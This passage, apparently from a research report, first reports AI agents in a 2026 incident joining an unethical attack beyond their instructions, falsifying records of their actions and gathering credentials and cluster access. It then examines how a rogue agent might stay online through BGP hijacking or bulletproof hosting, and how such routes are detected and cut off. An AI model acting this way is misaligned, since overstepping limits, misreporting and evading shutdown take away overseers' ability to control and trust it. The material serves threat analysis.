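Some evidence supports the view that the Hugging Face attack was misaligned collective behaviour. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, the investigators found falsified records of the agents' actions, though these were small tests.

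Cotra has since written that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. She worries that a group with more ambitious goals could hide inside an AI company and draw later models into its activities. She expects agents to be able to set up such a hidden deployment within about six months of the August report.

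Much of OpenAI's account supports Vishal Misra's objection, reported by Ortutay, that training and lax security were to blame. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says training had reinforced complex forms of cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

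But Anthropic no longer treats security as the whole explanation. In July, it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm. Mythos 5's behaviour changed little when researchers made it clearer that it might be on the real internet, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

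The two readings are largely compatible, since training can produce behaviour that developers did not intend. Most of the evidence, including the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own runs, suggests they were trying to pass their tests rather than stay online.

OpenAI found some exceptions, in which agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and login details that might be useful to the group. Those resources would also help the agents stay online, whether or not they intended that.

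### Hosting, addresses and shutdown

Neither the companies nor outside investigators reported that an agent in any of these incidents had rented a server from a criminal host, used hijacked internet addresses, or kept running after its developer shut down its model. Amodei's warning was about more capable agents.

The incidents were also a weak test of whether an agent could do these things, because the developers were not trying to stop their agents for most of the time they were active. Once OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, it took about three days to shut down the model family, apart from the version it missed. Most of the delay came from failing to notice the activity or understand how serious it was.

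Some of what happened inside OpenAI after the attack remains uncertain. Wijk and colleagues examined events only up to 13 July, six days before agents gained administrator access to the company's research cluster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Platformer, argues that the public evidence does not rule out hidden agents inside the company or even stolen weights. He doubts that either happened, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now. That argument is stronger against a large, destructive swarm than against a single quiet copy. OpenAI began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, which should have removed anything hiding there but could not remove a copy running elsewhere.

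## What have criminals gained from hijacked internet routes?

So far, the evidence of what hijacked routes are worth comes from human criminals, who used them in one of two ways in most public cases. Thieves diverted data on its way to somebody else, usually for minutes or hours, and stole from the senders. Spammers and fraudsters took over address blocks that the rightful holders were not using and sent their own traffic from them.

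An agent trying to stay online needs an address for its own traffic and has no particular need for other people's data. Hijacking would therefore serve it more as it serves spammers, who occupy unused blocks of addresses, than as it serves thieves, who collect what diverted visitors send.

### Thefts of cryptocurrency

Most of the thieves targeted cryptocurrency, probably because payments are quick and irreversible. Doug Madory, who analyses internet routing at the network monitoring company Kentik, describes three such cases from 2018 and 2022 (Madory, 2022, *What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?*).

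In April 2018, an attacker hijacked internet routes to an Amazon service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Some people trying to visit MyEtherWallet, an online cryptocurrency wallet, reached a fake copy of the site. Their browsers warned them, but some clicked past the warning and logged in, and the attacker emptied their accounts. The attacker stole $150,000 in cryptocurrency, according to Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018).

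In early 2022, attackers stole more than $2 million from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean exchange. They hijacked addresses belonging to Kakao, a company that hosted code used by the exchange's website, rather than the exchange's own addresses. This diverted traffic meant for Kakao to the attackers, who supplied an altered version of the code that sent users' money to them.

The timing is clearest for the third case, the theft of about $235,000 from users of Celer Bridge, a service for converting one cryptocurrency into another. The false route appeared at 19:39 UTC on 17 August 2022. It disappeared and returned three times before vanishing for good at 22:07, and victims lost money between 19:51 and 21:49. Amazon, which held the addresses, began announcing the same block itself only at 23:07, an hour after the false route had gone, so it was the attacker who ended the hijack.

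### Diverting the work of Bitcoin miners

Other hijackers have stolen cryptocurrency miners' computing work instead of coins. Most miners join a pool, whose server distributes calculations and divides the earnings among the members. A hijacker who diverts the miners' connections to an impostor pool can keep what the miners earn.

The first well-documented case of this kind ran from February to May 2014. *BGP Hijacking for Cryptocurrency Profit* (Litke and Stewart, 2014) found that one hijacker diverted traffic meant for 51 networks at 19 internet providers and earned an estimated $83,000. Individual losses could be tiny, and one miner who lost 8,000 Dogecoins, then worth a few dollars, did not immediately notice.

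Litke and Stewart traced every false announcement to one router at a Canadian internet provider. They could not tell whether the culprit was an employee, a former employee with a working password or an intruder. On 9 May, they sent their evidence to the upstream provider nearest the source, and the announcements stopped three days later.

A much larger campaign followed in November 2026. *SECURITY ALERT*, published on 25 November by the mining pool operator Braiins, describes 24 episodes in two weeks.

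| Dates | Where | Episodes | Mining sites in one episode | Length of one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–12 November | Latin America, mostly Brazil and Argentina | 19 | 120 to 400 | 1.5 minutes to 3 hours |
| 16 November | Brazil | 1 | 3 in the recorded traffic | 3 minutes |
| 20 November | Mostly Europe | 4 | 1,050 to 1,600 | 6 to 49 minutes |

The diversion peaked on 20 November, when the attacker was receiving 1.9 exahashes per second (1.9 billion billion attempts at the calculation that earns bitcoins). That was about one in 550 of all attempts worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026), which puts the diverted rewards at less than $17,000.

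The $17,000 is a small sum for so much mining power because the episodes were short. Miners worldwide receive about 450 new bitcoins a day, worth roughly $28 million at that week's price of about $62,000. A 1/550 share of that is about $50,000 a day, but only about $1,700 over 49 minutes, the length of the longest episode in Europe. The $17,000 is therefore probably a limit for the whole campaign, not for each episode. The 2014 hijacker earned about five times as much with far less mining power by continuing for months.

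The diverted Bitcoin mining machines could not run an AI agent's language model, because their chips are built for one calculation. The attacker also never controlled the machines, and Braiins found no break-in at the miners' sites or at its own pool. The owners kept the machines and paid for the electricity while the attacker collected the results.

Braiins published its alert five days after the last episode it listed, and called the attack a live threat. It recommended that miners use connections that verify the pool's identity, which would prevent an impostor from exploiting a diverted connection.

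### A hijack that delivered malicious software

In August 2026, a hijacker used diverted traffic to take control of servers. The hijacker targeted Softaculous, whose Virtualizor software lets hosting firms run many customers' virtual machines on one physical server. Its update service used a block of 256 IP addresses at Hetzner, a German hosting company.

Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, dates the first false announcement to 20:57 UTC on 28 August. Nearly 12 hours later, Hetzner began announcing the address block itself, and the diversion stopped within minutes. Hetzner withdrew its announcement that afternoon, and the hijack returned in the evening. It ended the next morning when Hetzner announced the block again and kept the announcement in place.

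The company's own account, Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), says Hetzner first acted only after Softaculous had reported the hijack and escalated repeatedly. The incident lasted about 33 hours, and the hijack was active for about 22 of them.

Even during those 22 hours, the false route kept appearing and disappearing, and a network carrying it repeatedly suppressed it for being unstable. Softaculous reconstructed the diversion from public data collected at 368 points around the internet. About 72% of those points would have sent traffic for the block to the attacker at the peak, and about 28% on average over the whole incident. The reconstruction suggests that the route was gone almost everywhere for more than four hours of the first night, though it may have missed some short reappearances.

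A Virtualizor server that checked for updates during the hijack could receive a malicious package. Softaculous believes this happened to only a handful of servers, but it cannot list them all because the requests went to the attacker's server and never appeared in the company's logs. Security Arsenal (2026) reports that one hosting firm checked its 34 Virtualizor servers and found that the attacker had gained full control of five, or about 15%. The rate across all Virtualizor users is probably lower, since a firm that finds a problem has more reason to publish its results than one that finds nothing.

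The attacker's motive is still unclear. On a mailing list for European network operators, Hank (2026) asked how the attacker could make money from an attack that took so much effort and depended on which servers happened to check for updates.

Of the diversion cases, this one comes closest to persistence, because the attacker gained control of computers and could keep using them after the routes returned to normal. Softaculous had to ask every Virtualizor operator to check for signs of the malicious package, and an infected server remained compromised until its operator found and removed the package. But the hijack only helped the attacker break in. After that, how long the attacker could stay depended on the servers' owners, as it does when criminals get in with a stolen password.

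### Occupying unused addresses

Criminals who occupy an address block want to use it as their own. Mail providers and websites often reject visitors whose addresses have a record of abuse, so spammers and fraudsters need a regular supply of addresses with no such record. Many organisations received large blocks decades ago and have never used all of them. An unused block has no customers to complain when a stranger starts announcing it.

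The latest public case was still unresolved at the start of December 2026. Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT* describes a network that in October took a name resembling that of NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other abuse, found that since early November the network had been involved in announcing 31 address blocks belonging to others, about 150,000 addresses in total. Most of these addresses were in two blocks of 65,536 held by the German industrial company Siemens. Some blocks were active for only a few hours.

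Spamhaus linked the false NTT network to a business that advertises hosting with many different addresses, including some that appear to belong to households. It noted that such a business would have to invest far more if it bought or rented its addresses legitimately. Avoiding that expense is a plausible motive, but the link to the business is based on registration and routing records, and no court has examined it.

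In an earlier warning, Spamhaus reported that 52 long-dormant North American networks had become active within a few days. They held about 230,000 addresses, which Spamhaus valued at $5 million to $6 million, or $22 to $26 each. At that price, the addresses in the false NTT case would cost more than $3 million. A hijacker cannot sell the addresses as a rightful holder could, so the gain is what the hijacker avoids paying to rent or buy addresses for as long as the hijacked ones keep working.

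Hijacked addresses may also lose their value before anyone cuts off the route. *Spamhaus Lists 150,000 Hijacked IPs From a Fake NTT Network* (Touil, 2026) reports that Spamhaus has added the false NTT network's blocks to two of its blocklists. One of these lists is designed to let networks refuse all traffic to and from the worst address blocks. Criminals can still use the addresses to reach anyone who does not use the lists, but the addresses no longer have the clean record that made them attractive.

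A dormant block of IP addresses that reappears may not have been hijacked. In one case, a leasing firm told Spamhaus that the owners had allowed it to lease the addresses to its clients, but Spamhaus still had questions about who had authorised the route announcements. After Spamhaus warned one affected company, TransAlta, it regained full control of its block of 65,536 addresses and secured the block with signed records.

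Some networks have hijacked addresses repeatedly. The best known is probably Bitcanal, which lost its connections in 2018. Much of the pressure came from one campaigner, who complained publicly to the companies connecting it to the internet. A post on NANOG, a mailing list for North American network operators, accused Bitcanal of a long history of hijacks and its upstream providers of making them possible by selling it connections. According to the post, Spamhaus had already blocklisted most or all of Bitcanal's addresses, but this had not stopped the hijacks.

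Bitcanal was stopped by the loss of its providers. In a later post to the NANOG mailing list, *AS205869, AS57166* (2018), the campaigner wrote that it had been "kicked from essentially the whole Internet". He also described another operation that had apparently hijacked address blocks to lease to spammers, who spread their messages over many addresses so that no single one attracts attention. The campaigner is not a neutral witness, and the posts do not show how much either operation earned.

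### The 3ve advertising fraud

The advertising fraud 3ve (pronounced "Eve") is the clearest example of how hijacked addresses can help people who already have computers. Advertisers pay based on how many people see or click on their ads. The criminals behind 3ve created fake websites, filled them with ads and sent automated visitors to view them.

According to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Massive Ad Fraud Scheme Relied on BGP Hijacking* (2018), the fraud's operators used a thousand servers in data centres to impersonate human visitors. Billions of views from so few machines would normally have looked suspicious, so the operators passed the traffic through a large pool of addresses to make it appear to come from many places.

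CISA's *3ve*, a US government alert from 2018, says the fraud operation controlled more than 1.7 million addresses over a ten-day sample period. Some belonged to computers infected with malicious software and others came from hijacked routes. According to SecurityWeek, the part of the fraud that relied on hijacking used between 200,000 and 500,000 hijacked addresses from company data centres and about 5,000 infected devices. Another part used 700,000 infected Windows computers.

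It is difficult to estimate how much the criminals earned from the hijacking itself. In the press release *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York alleges that businesses paid more than $29 million for fake views between December 2015 and October 2018, but this figure covers a scheme that ran on infected computers. The hijacked addresses seem to belong to a second set of equipment, which combined data-centre servers in Germany with a smaller botnet. Prosecutors gave no separate loss figure for that equipment.

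The same indictment covers an earlier fraud called Methbot. According to prosecutors, its operators leased more than 650,000 addresses without hijacking any routes, and registered them under false details so that more than 1,900 rented servers appeared to be home computers. Advertisers lost more than $7 million between September 2014 and December 2016. This kind of fraud therefore got addresses from leasing and infected computers as well as from hijacking.

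3ve's fraud lasted for years, but investigators could end it without recovering the hijacked routes because it needed servers, domain names, infected computers and bank accounts as well as addresses, and they could go after all of them at once. Police arrested two of the three men charged over the botnet scheme, one in Malaysia and one in Estonia. The FBI took control of 31 domain names and obtained warrants to search 89 servers, and the authorities seized bank accounts in Switzerland and elsewhere. Engadget (2018) reports that a group of 16 organisations formed by Google watched the operation for several months before shutting it down. Its traffic collapsed within 18 hours.

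### How long hijacks last

Thefts tend to be short. The Celer Bridge hijack lasted two and a half hours, and the longest diversion of Bitcoin miners lasted about three. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against Chinese carriers, half the announcements lasted no more than 5.5 minutes and the longest lasted 138 minutes, according to BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026).

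Defenders don't deserve all the credit for this. Litke and Stewart think the 2014 hijacker worked in short bursts so that the operation could continue for months, and miners who had already been diverted stayed with the impostor pool after each burst ended. Defenders can also be slow when they have to act. Sermpezis, Kotronis and colleagues wrote in *ARTEMIS* (2018) that confirming and countering a hijack could take up to several days. In the Softaculous case, Hetzner needed almost 12 hours, even with the victim asking for help.

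Occupations can last much longer, because the rightful holder may not be watching. One confirmed hijack in 2011 lasted from April to August, and the false NTT network had been active for about a month when Spamhaus wrote about it. But a months-long operation may not keep the same addresses. In *Prefix hijacking, how to prevent and fix currently*, on the NANOG mailing list, a network operator described a hijacker who moved through mostly unused blocks from around the world, announcing each for an hour or two.

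Changing addresses so often suits a spammer, who can send a batch of messages from each block, but it would suit a server much less, because programs and people need to know where to reach it. The public cases may understate how long hijackers can hold addresses, since unnoticed hijacks don't become public.

### What the hijackers still needed

In all of these cases, the hijackers needed computers from somewhere else. The thieves needed a server to receive the diverted traffic. According to Shadowserver's *3ve Takedown / Operation Eversion*, the 3ve operators used rented data-centre resources and two botnets. The Softaculous hijacker was the only one who gained control of other people's machines, and that required malicious software as well as a false route.

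A hijacker must also either run a network that another network has agreed to connect to or gain access to one that is already connected, as probably happened in Canada in 2014. Litke and Stewart explain that two networks exchange routes only after people at both have set up the connection, so a stranger cannot just start announcing addresses to the internet.

This limits what a hijacked route could offer a rogue agent. A server on a connected network can already have a working address, so an agent running on one wouldn't need to hijack a route to get online. Hijacking could give it more addresses, or addresses that hide who is using them. Hugging Face's rejection of requests from an OpenAI server suggests that these could be useful to an agent. But the agent would still depend on whoever supplied the machine and on the network that passed on its route announcements.

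How serious this weakness is depends on how the neighbouring network responds. The 2014 hijacks stopped three days after Litke and Stewart contacted the right provider. In the false NTT case, Spamhaus sent notices to Siemens and the networks carrying the routes on 12 November, but none had replied by 4 December.

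## How are hijacked routes detected and cut off?

A hijacker can't easily keep a hijacked route secret and still get much use out of it. Data can reach the hijacker only through a network that has accepted the false route, and such networks often pass the route on to their neighbours. A server at a hijacked address can send a request to any website, but the reply, too, comes back only if a network along the way has accepted the false route.

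Two public projects, RIPE RIS and RouteViews, archive these announcements. Hundreds of routers around the world send the projects copies of the routes they receive, and anyone can download the records, so researchers can reconstruct a hijack months later.

Some hijacks are hard to detect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, searched two months of archives from 2025 for hijacks that victims would have trouble noticing. They found 110 suspected cases, most of them visible from three or fewer of more than 370 monitoring points. About 69% lasted a week or less. Seventeen lasted more than a month, but they attributed 14 of those to bad network management rather than attacks.

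An apparent hijack seen at only one monitoring point can also be a false alarm. In May 2026, someone on the NANOG mailing list accused a network of hijacking routes from several Chinese carriers. According to a reply on the list, the routes had appeared on only one website, because of a fault in how it collected data, and had never spread to the public internet.

### Filters at the upstream provider

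The first network to receive a false announcement has the earliest chance to stop it. An upstream provider can keep a list of the address blocks each customer may announce and ignore announcements of any others. In the invented example of Alder, the small hosting firm, its provider Birch would accept 203.0.113.0/24 from Alder and discard any announcement of other people's addresses.

In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to YouTube's addresses. According to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026), the company's upstream provider accepted the announcement and passed it to the rest of the internet. YouTube traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for about two hours.

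Filters also prevent route leaks, which news reports often confuse with hijacks. A leak occurs when a network passes a genuine route to a neighbour that should not receive it, for example by offering to carry traffic between two of its providers. xTom's *What Is BGP Route Leak Detection* (2026), a hosting company's guide, attributes almost all leaks to a missing filter, whereas hijacks are often malicious.

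### Checking the origin

If a provider doesn't filter its customers' announcements, networks further away can use route origin validation to recognise false ones. The holder of an address block publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce the block, and other networks compare the announcements they receive with the record.

Suppose Alder has published a record that allows its network, number 64500, to announce 203.0.113.0/24. Cedar, the network that serves households, checks every route it receives. A newcomer called Dogwood, number 64503, announces two blocks, including Alder's.

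| Block | Announced by | Signed record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.0/24 | 64500 (Alder) | Allows 64500 | Valid |
| 203.0.113.0/24 | 64503 (Dogwood) | Allows only 64500 | Invalid |
| 198.51.100.0/24 | 64503 (Dogwood) | None | Not found |

*Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rules. A route is valid if at least one record matches both its block and its origin. It is invalid if records cover the block but none matches. If no record covers the block, the result is "not found", and Cedar can't tell whether Dogwood is the rightful holder or a hijacker.

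Networks generally accept routes with the result "not found". A reader's comment under APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) explains why. If networks rejected such routes, a registry that lost its records by mistake could make everyone's addresses unreachable. (APNIC is the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.)

Each network also decides for itself whether to reject invalid routes, use them only as a last resort or treat them like any others. Many invalid routes are honest mistakes. For example, if Alder moved its block to a second network and forgot to update the record, its own route would become invalid.

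For an organisation with unused addresses, the most useful record is one that allows no network to announce them. Any announcement of those addresses is then invalid, even if nobody at the organisation is watching. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that China's national registry had 439 such records in July 2026, up from one in April.

### How many networks sign and check

By 28 September 2026, 70.3% of internet routes were valid, up from 54.0% a year earlier, according to IPinfo. The share had risen by only three to four percentage points in each of the two previous years. Much of the jump came from China, where the share of addresses in valid routes rose from 3.7% to 83.0%. According to Kentik, most of that change happened between April and July.

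Signing a record has no effect unless other networks check it, and far fewer networks check records than sign them. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 26.6% of measurement points worldwide were on networks that rejected invalid routes in February. Chen and colleagues counted networks instead and identified 7,275 out of 77,600 that did so in March 2025, or about 9%. Operators often put off checking because they fear cutting off legitimate traffic.

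Both figures understate the protection, because one large network can block a false route for many smaller ones behind it. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* notes that Sparkle, one of the world's largest carriers, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026. By September, a typical invalid route reached two of the routers that supply the public archives, compared with 596 for a valid route and 595 for one without a record. Most of these invalid routes are probably mistakes, but the check stops a hijacker's route in the same way.

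Between April and July 2026, Tian and colleagues traced the paths of data sent from 1,811 networks to address blocks with invalid routes, using IPv6, the newer version of the internet's address system. Fewer than 10% of the traces led only to the invalid origin when an acceptable route also existed, compared with about a quarter when there was no alternative.

The second figure is more relevant to someone occupying an unused block, since the rightful holder often announces no competing route. It suggests that such a block, once it has a signed record, would be unreachable from much of the internet. The figure is approximate because many traces were incomplete. Blocks whose invalid routes had no apparent legitimate explanation were reachable from far fewer places than the rest, so a hijacker's block would probably be reachable from fewer places than average.

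### Alerts, blocklists and disconnection

Origin validation did not stop the August 2026 attack on Softaculous, a company whose update server used Hetzner's addresses. The false route still showed Hetzner as its origin, and Hetzner's signed record was broader than necessary, so the route counted as valid. Madory thinks a stricter record would have greatly limited the route's spread.

Monitoring might have caught the hijack sooner. Address holders can use services that compare new announcements with the expected ones and alert them to changes. Madory writes that the warning sign in this case was a new block that almost every monitoring point could reach only through one unfamiliar provider. An alert doesn't remove the route, so somebody at Hetzner still had to announce the block or persuade another network to act.

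Blocklists let other networks cut off hijacked routes without waiting for the address holder to act. Besides its lists of address blocks, Spamhaus publishes a list of network numbers that spammers or other criminals control or have hijacked. A network that uses this list can ignore everything a listed network announces, which helps against spammers who keep changing address blocks.

But the network number on a hijacked route may belong to another victim, so blocking it can punish the wrong company. In July 2025, someone hijacked addresses belonging to LACNIC, the registry for Latin America, three times in four days, for about 20, 15 and 5 minutes. A small Indonesian internet provider was suspected until APNIC and the other registries involved established that an impostor had been using its name and number.

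LACNIC first heard of the problem from someone whose emails were not arriving. The hijacks had apparently stopped by the time the registries traced the connection to a multinational upstream provider, which the impostor had also deceived. The provider then disconnected the impostor, which removed the means of restarting the hijacks. APNIC concluded that providers should check new customers' identities more carefully before connecting them.

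Disconnection works against any kind of false route, whatever the signed records allow, but only if the provider cooperates, as Bitcanal's providers eventually did.

### The campaign against Chinese carriers

The campaign that BGPKIT described in November 2026 tested these defences for four months. Between 10 June and 7 July, two networks announced 13 blocks of 256 addresses within the address space of three Chinese carriers. None of the blocks had a signed record, so networks that checked the announcements got the result "not found" and had no reason to reject them. By November, signed records covered 12 of the blocks, and the same announcements for those 12 would have been invalid.

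On 19 July, the announcements began showing the rightful carrier as the origin, with the false information elsewhere in the path. Origin validation checks only the origin, so it had no grounds to reject them.

The scale also grew. On the first day of this phase, the false paths affected six large blocks containing about 1.44 million addresses, and a snapshot on 1 August contained 1,294 blocks. The number later fell to 225 and then to 76, where it stayed from 29 September to 14 October. After that, the false paths disappeared from BGPKIT's snapshots.

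BGPKIT nearly missed this phase because it first searched the archives only for false origins and concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July. It found the rest of the campaign when it searched whole paths.

The change came just after the Chinese carriers had signed most of their routes. It may have been a response to the new records, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

The later phase lasted almost three months, far longer than most publicly known hijacks. However, BGPKIT reconstructed it from one snapshot a day at one collector, which can't show whether the routes stayed up between snapshots. Routing archives also don't record how much traffic took the false paths or what happened to it, and the dates don't show whether a provider cut the routes off or the people behind them stopped on their own.

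### Checking the path

A newer kind of signed record, called ASPA, addresses the weakness that the later phase exposed. A network uses it to publish a list of its upstream providers. Alder's list would contain only Birch. If Cedar received a route showing Dogwood as Alder's provider, Cedar could check the list and reject the route, even though the origin was correct.

The same check catches many route leaks, and it can work even if other networks along the path don't perform it (APNIC, 2026). It makes a convincing false path harder to construct, but not impossible.

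ASPA is still too rare to offer much protection. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that about 0.5% of networks had published a list. Qrator Labs' *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) put the share at 2.3% in July, and the number of records had risen from 556 to 2,269 since the start of the year. Three of the five regional registries supported the lists by July, and APNIC expected the other two to follow by the end of 2026. But few networks were checking routes against the lists. The technical standard was also unfinished. In June, *ASPA RPKI BGP Path Verification* (Bruijnzeels, 2026) reported only that its designers seemed to have finally agreed.

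### Are hijacks becoming rarer?

Qrator Labs, a company that protects websites from attacks, counts routing incidents that spread widely enough to be called global. The table combines its reports for the second and third quarters of 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026. It also includes later figures, released under the name Curator, from CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026), a Russian news report.

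| Quarter | Global leaks | Global hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 10 | 4 |
| July–September 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| January–March 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| April–June 2026 | 7 | 0 |
| July–September 2026 | 11 | 1 |

The combined total of hijacks and leaks rose from 5 in the third quarter of 2025 to 12 a year later. Leaks account for the whole increase, so the higher total doesn't mean that hijacking is on the rise.

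The hijack column is also incomplete. An incident counts as global only if it affects enough blocks and networks and spreads far enough. The campaign against the Chinese carriers began in June 2026, but Qrator Labs recorded no global hijacks that quarter. The one hijack in the next quarter appears to be the attack on Softaculous, so the count probably also leaves out the false paths or treats them as leaks.

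The number of networks involved in hijacks of any size has fallen steadily, from a monthly average of 8,587 in 2025 to 6,047 in the second quarter of 2026. Qrator Labs thinks signed origin records are the likely reason, which fits the timing. But if it mainly looks for false origins, as BGPKIT's first search did, some of the decline could come from hijackers switching to false paths.

### Staying at a hijacked address

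A hijacker who needs an address for ten minutes can be gone before anyone reads the alert, but a server that has to be reachable for months needs its route to stay up. Public archives record that route the whole time, including the networks that pass it on, so investigators know which companies to call. The address holder can publish a stricter record or announce the addresses itself, the upstream provider can disconnect the hijacker, and other networks can refuse the traffic.

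Any of them may be slow to act or never notice, so a rogue agent could stay online for a long time but could not count on it.

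## How does bulletproof hosting stay online, and what ends it?

Criminals who need a server to stay reachable can rent one from a bulletproof host, which is simpler than hijacking addresses. The host supplies a working address with the server and ignores complaints about it. Some of these businesses have lasted more than a decade, while others have lost their internet connection in a day.

### What the customers buy

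Bulletproof hosts sell much the same things as ordinary hosting companies, mainly servers and addresses. Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, reports in *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) that their usual customers include people running botnet command servers, fake login pages and illegal marketplaces. Ransomware groups, which lock or steal victims' files and demand payment, also use these hosts to publish the files of victims who refuse to pay.

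Payments to Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, illustrate the mix of customers. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports an analysis by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Nearly 44% of the direct payments that TRM counted in 2026 came from one Russian drug marketplace. Nearly 17% came from a sextortion scheme, which blackmails people over intimate images, almost 13% from a service that disguises the origin of cryptocurrency, and nearly 5% from ransomware. Virtualine received almost a fifth of the illicit money that TRM traced to bulletproof hosts that year, though it was not among the largest hosts by total receipts.

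These businesses sometimes operate openly. Media Land was incorporated in 2015 and had a corporate office in St. Petersburg, according to KEYT, a California television station. US prosecutors have charged its alleged operators. Virtualine advertised on criminal forums. The U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) quotes a message in which Virtualine invited every kind of illegal activity except terrorism and child abuse material. But prosecutors say it knowingly hosted a forum selling child abuse material, despite notices from police in three countries.

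### Why complaints fail

Someone who finds a criminal server normally complains to the hosting company, which can switch it off. A bulletproof host may ignore the complaint or only pretend to act on it. Intel 471's *Zservers* (2025) describes a US allegation about Zservers, a host in Barnaul, Russia. In 2023, a Lebanese company complained that a machine on Zservers' network had been used in a ransomware attack. Zservers allegedly replied that it had cut off the machine's address, but gave the customer using it a new one.

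The next step is to go to the police, but the operators often live where foreign police cannot arrest them. The US State Department has accused Russia of giving cybercriminals a safe harbour. The servers may be in a more cooperative country, but if police there seize them, the operators can rent more.

The victim can also complain to the company that supplies the host. Many bulletproof hosts rent servers from legitimate companies and resell them, so the supplier sees one bad customer among thousands. It may suspend the server in the complaint without learning that a criminal business rents others from it or its competitors.

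A supplier that recognises the host and drops it may later accept the same people under another company name. Virtualine, which used at least five other names, sold switching companies as an extra service. In March 2026, it offered to move a customer's server to a shell company with no visible link to Virtualine if it received an official police request.

Some suppliers also tolerate the abuse or are slow to act on it. Intel 471 says relationships with upstream networks help make these hosts hard to remove. Bitcanal, the network that repeatedly hijacked addresses, kept its providers for a long time for similar reasons.

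### Inside MaxiDed

The most detailed evidence about the bulletproof hosting business comes from MaxiDed, a host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. They arrested its alleged owner and its administrator, and seized more than seven years of records. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) used these records to reconstruct MaxiDed's suppliers, customers and finances.

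MaxiDed had no network or addresses of its own. It ran an online shop in which 14 outside merchants offered servers belonging to legitimate hosting companies. Each server was listed with the kinds of abuse it allowed. When a customer ordered one, the merchant rented it from the legitimate company. MaxiDed handled the payment and kept 20%. Customers didn't know the merchants existed.

The servers came from 394 legitimate companies. Fifteen of them supplied half of the servers sold for abusive use, but the merchants could have turned to hundreds of others if those 15 had refused. Outsiders had little chance of tracing the resale. Noroozian and colleagues checked the public address records for 220 of the servers and found that none pointed to MaxiDed and 76% gave no sign that anyone had resold the address.

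Merchants charged a modest premium for allowing abuse, although the researchers had expected high prices. The median physical server cost $146 a month if the merchant allowed abuse and $95 if not. For virtual servers, the figures were $35 and $25. The premium was much larger for the three riskiest of five categories of activity, where median prices ranged from about twice to 3.5 times the price of a server that didn't allow abuse. One reason for the modest premium may be oversupply, since customers bought only about a fifth of the nearly 15,000 abuse-tolerant packages that the merchants listed.

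MaxiDed was not very profitable. It took in about $3.4 million over seven years and had about $280,000 left after paying merchants and suppliers, from which it still had to pay for staff, offices and equipment. It lost money in 2017 and in the first months of 2018. The accounts somewhat understate how well the host did, because its operators also ran a file-sharing service on MaxiDed servers and never paid the bills of about $400,000. That service, a major hub for child sexual abuse material, made about $4.4 million. Noroozian and colleagues suspect that MaxiDed was worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business.

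MaxiDed's customers got less protection than the word "bulletproof" suggests. They paid in advance and received no refund if the legitimate company shut down a server early. When one customer protested about a suspension, MaxiDed demanded a $300 "abuse fee" to restore the server. Noroozian and colleagues argue that "agile abuse enabler" is a better name for this kind of host, because it makes servers easy to replace but leaves customers to keep their own services running.

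About 19% of servers went offline before their lease ended. The highest share was 23%, in a category with a typical lease of 90 days. If each lease carried that same risk independently, a customer who took four in a row would have about a 35% chance of getting through the year without an early shutdown (0.77⁴). Customers with the riskiest activities typically leased for only a month at a time, and those whose servers went offline early lost a median of six paid days.

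These figures also mean that most servers ran undisturbed for as long as the customer had paid. Public lists of abusive addresses missed most of the servers. In 2016, the list with the most matches flagged only 85 of the 985 MaxiDed addresses that the researchers could link to websites.

### Disconnecting a host

MaxiDed's structure was partly a response to what had happened to older hosts, which ran their own networks. The best-known example is McColo, a Californian company whose servers controlled several major botnets. Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008) reports that the journalist Brian Krebs collected evidence about McColo for months, then contacted its two main upstream providers. They cut it off on 11 November 2008. As in the Alder example, its servers became unreachable although nobody had touched them.

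Shutting down McColo cut spam sharply, but estimates of the drop differed. Spamhaus measured a fall of about 60%, while others reported falls of between 5% and 90%. Spamhaus attributed the low figures to companies that counted only the messages left after a first round of filtering. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton confirmed the drop in email arriving at a medium-sized British internet provider.

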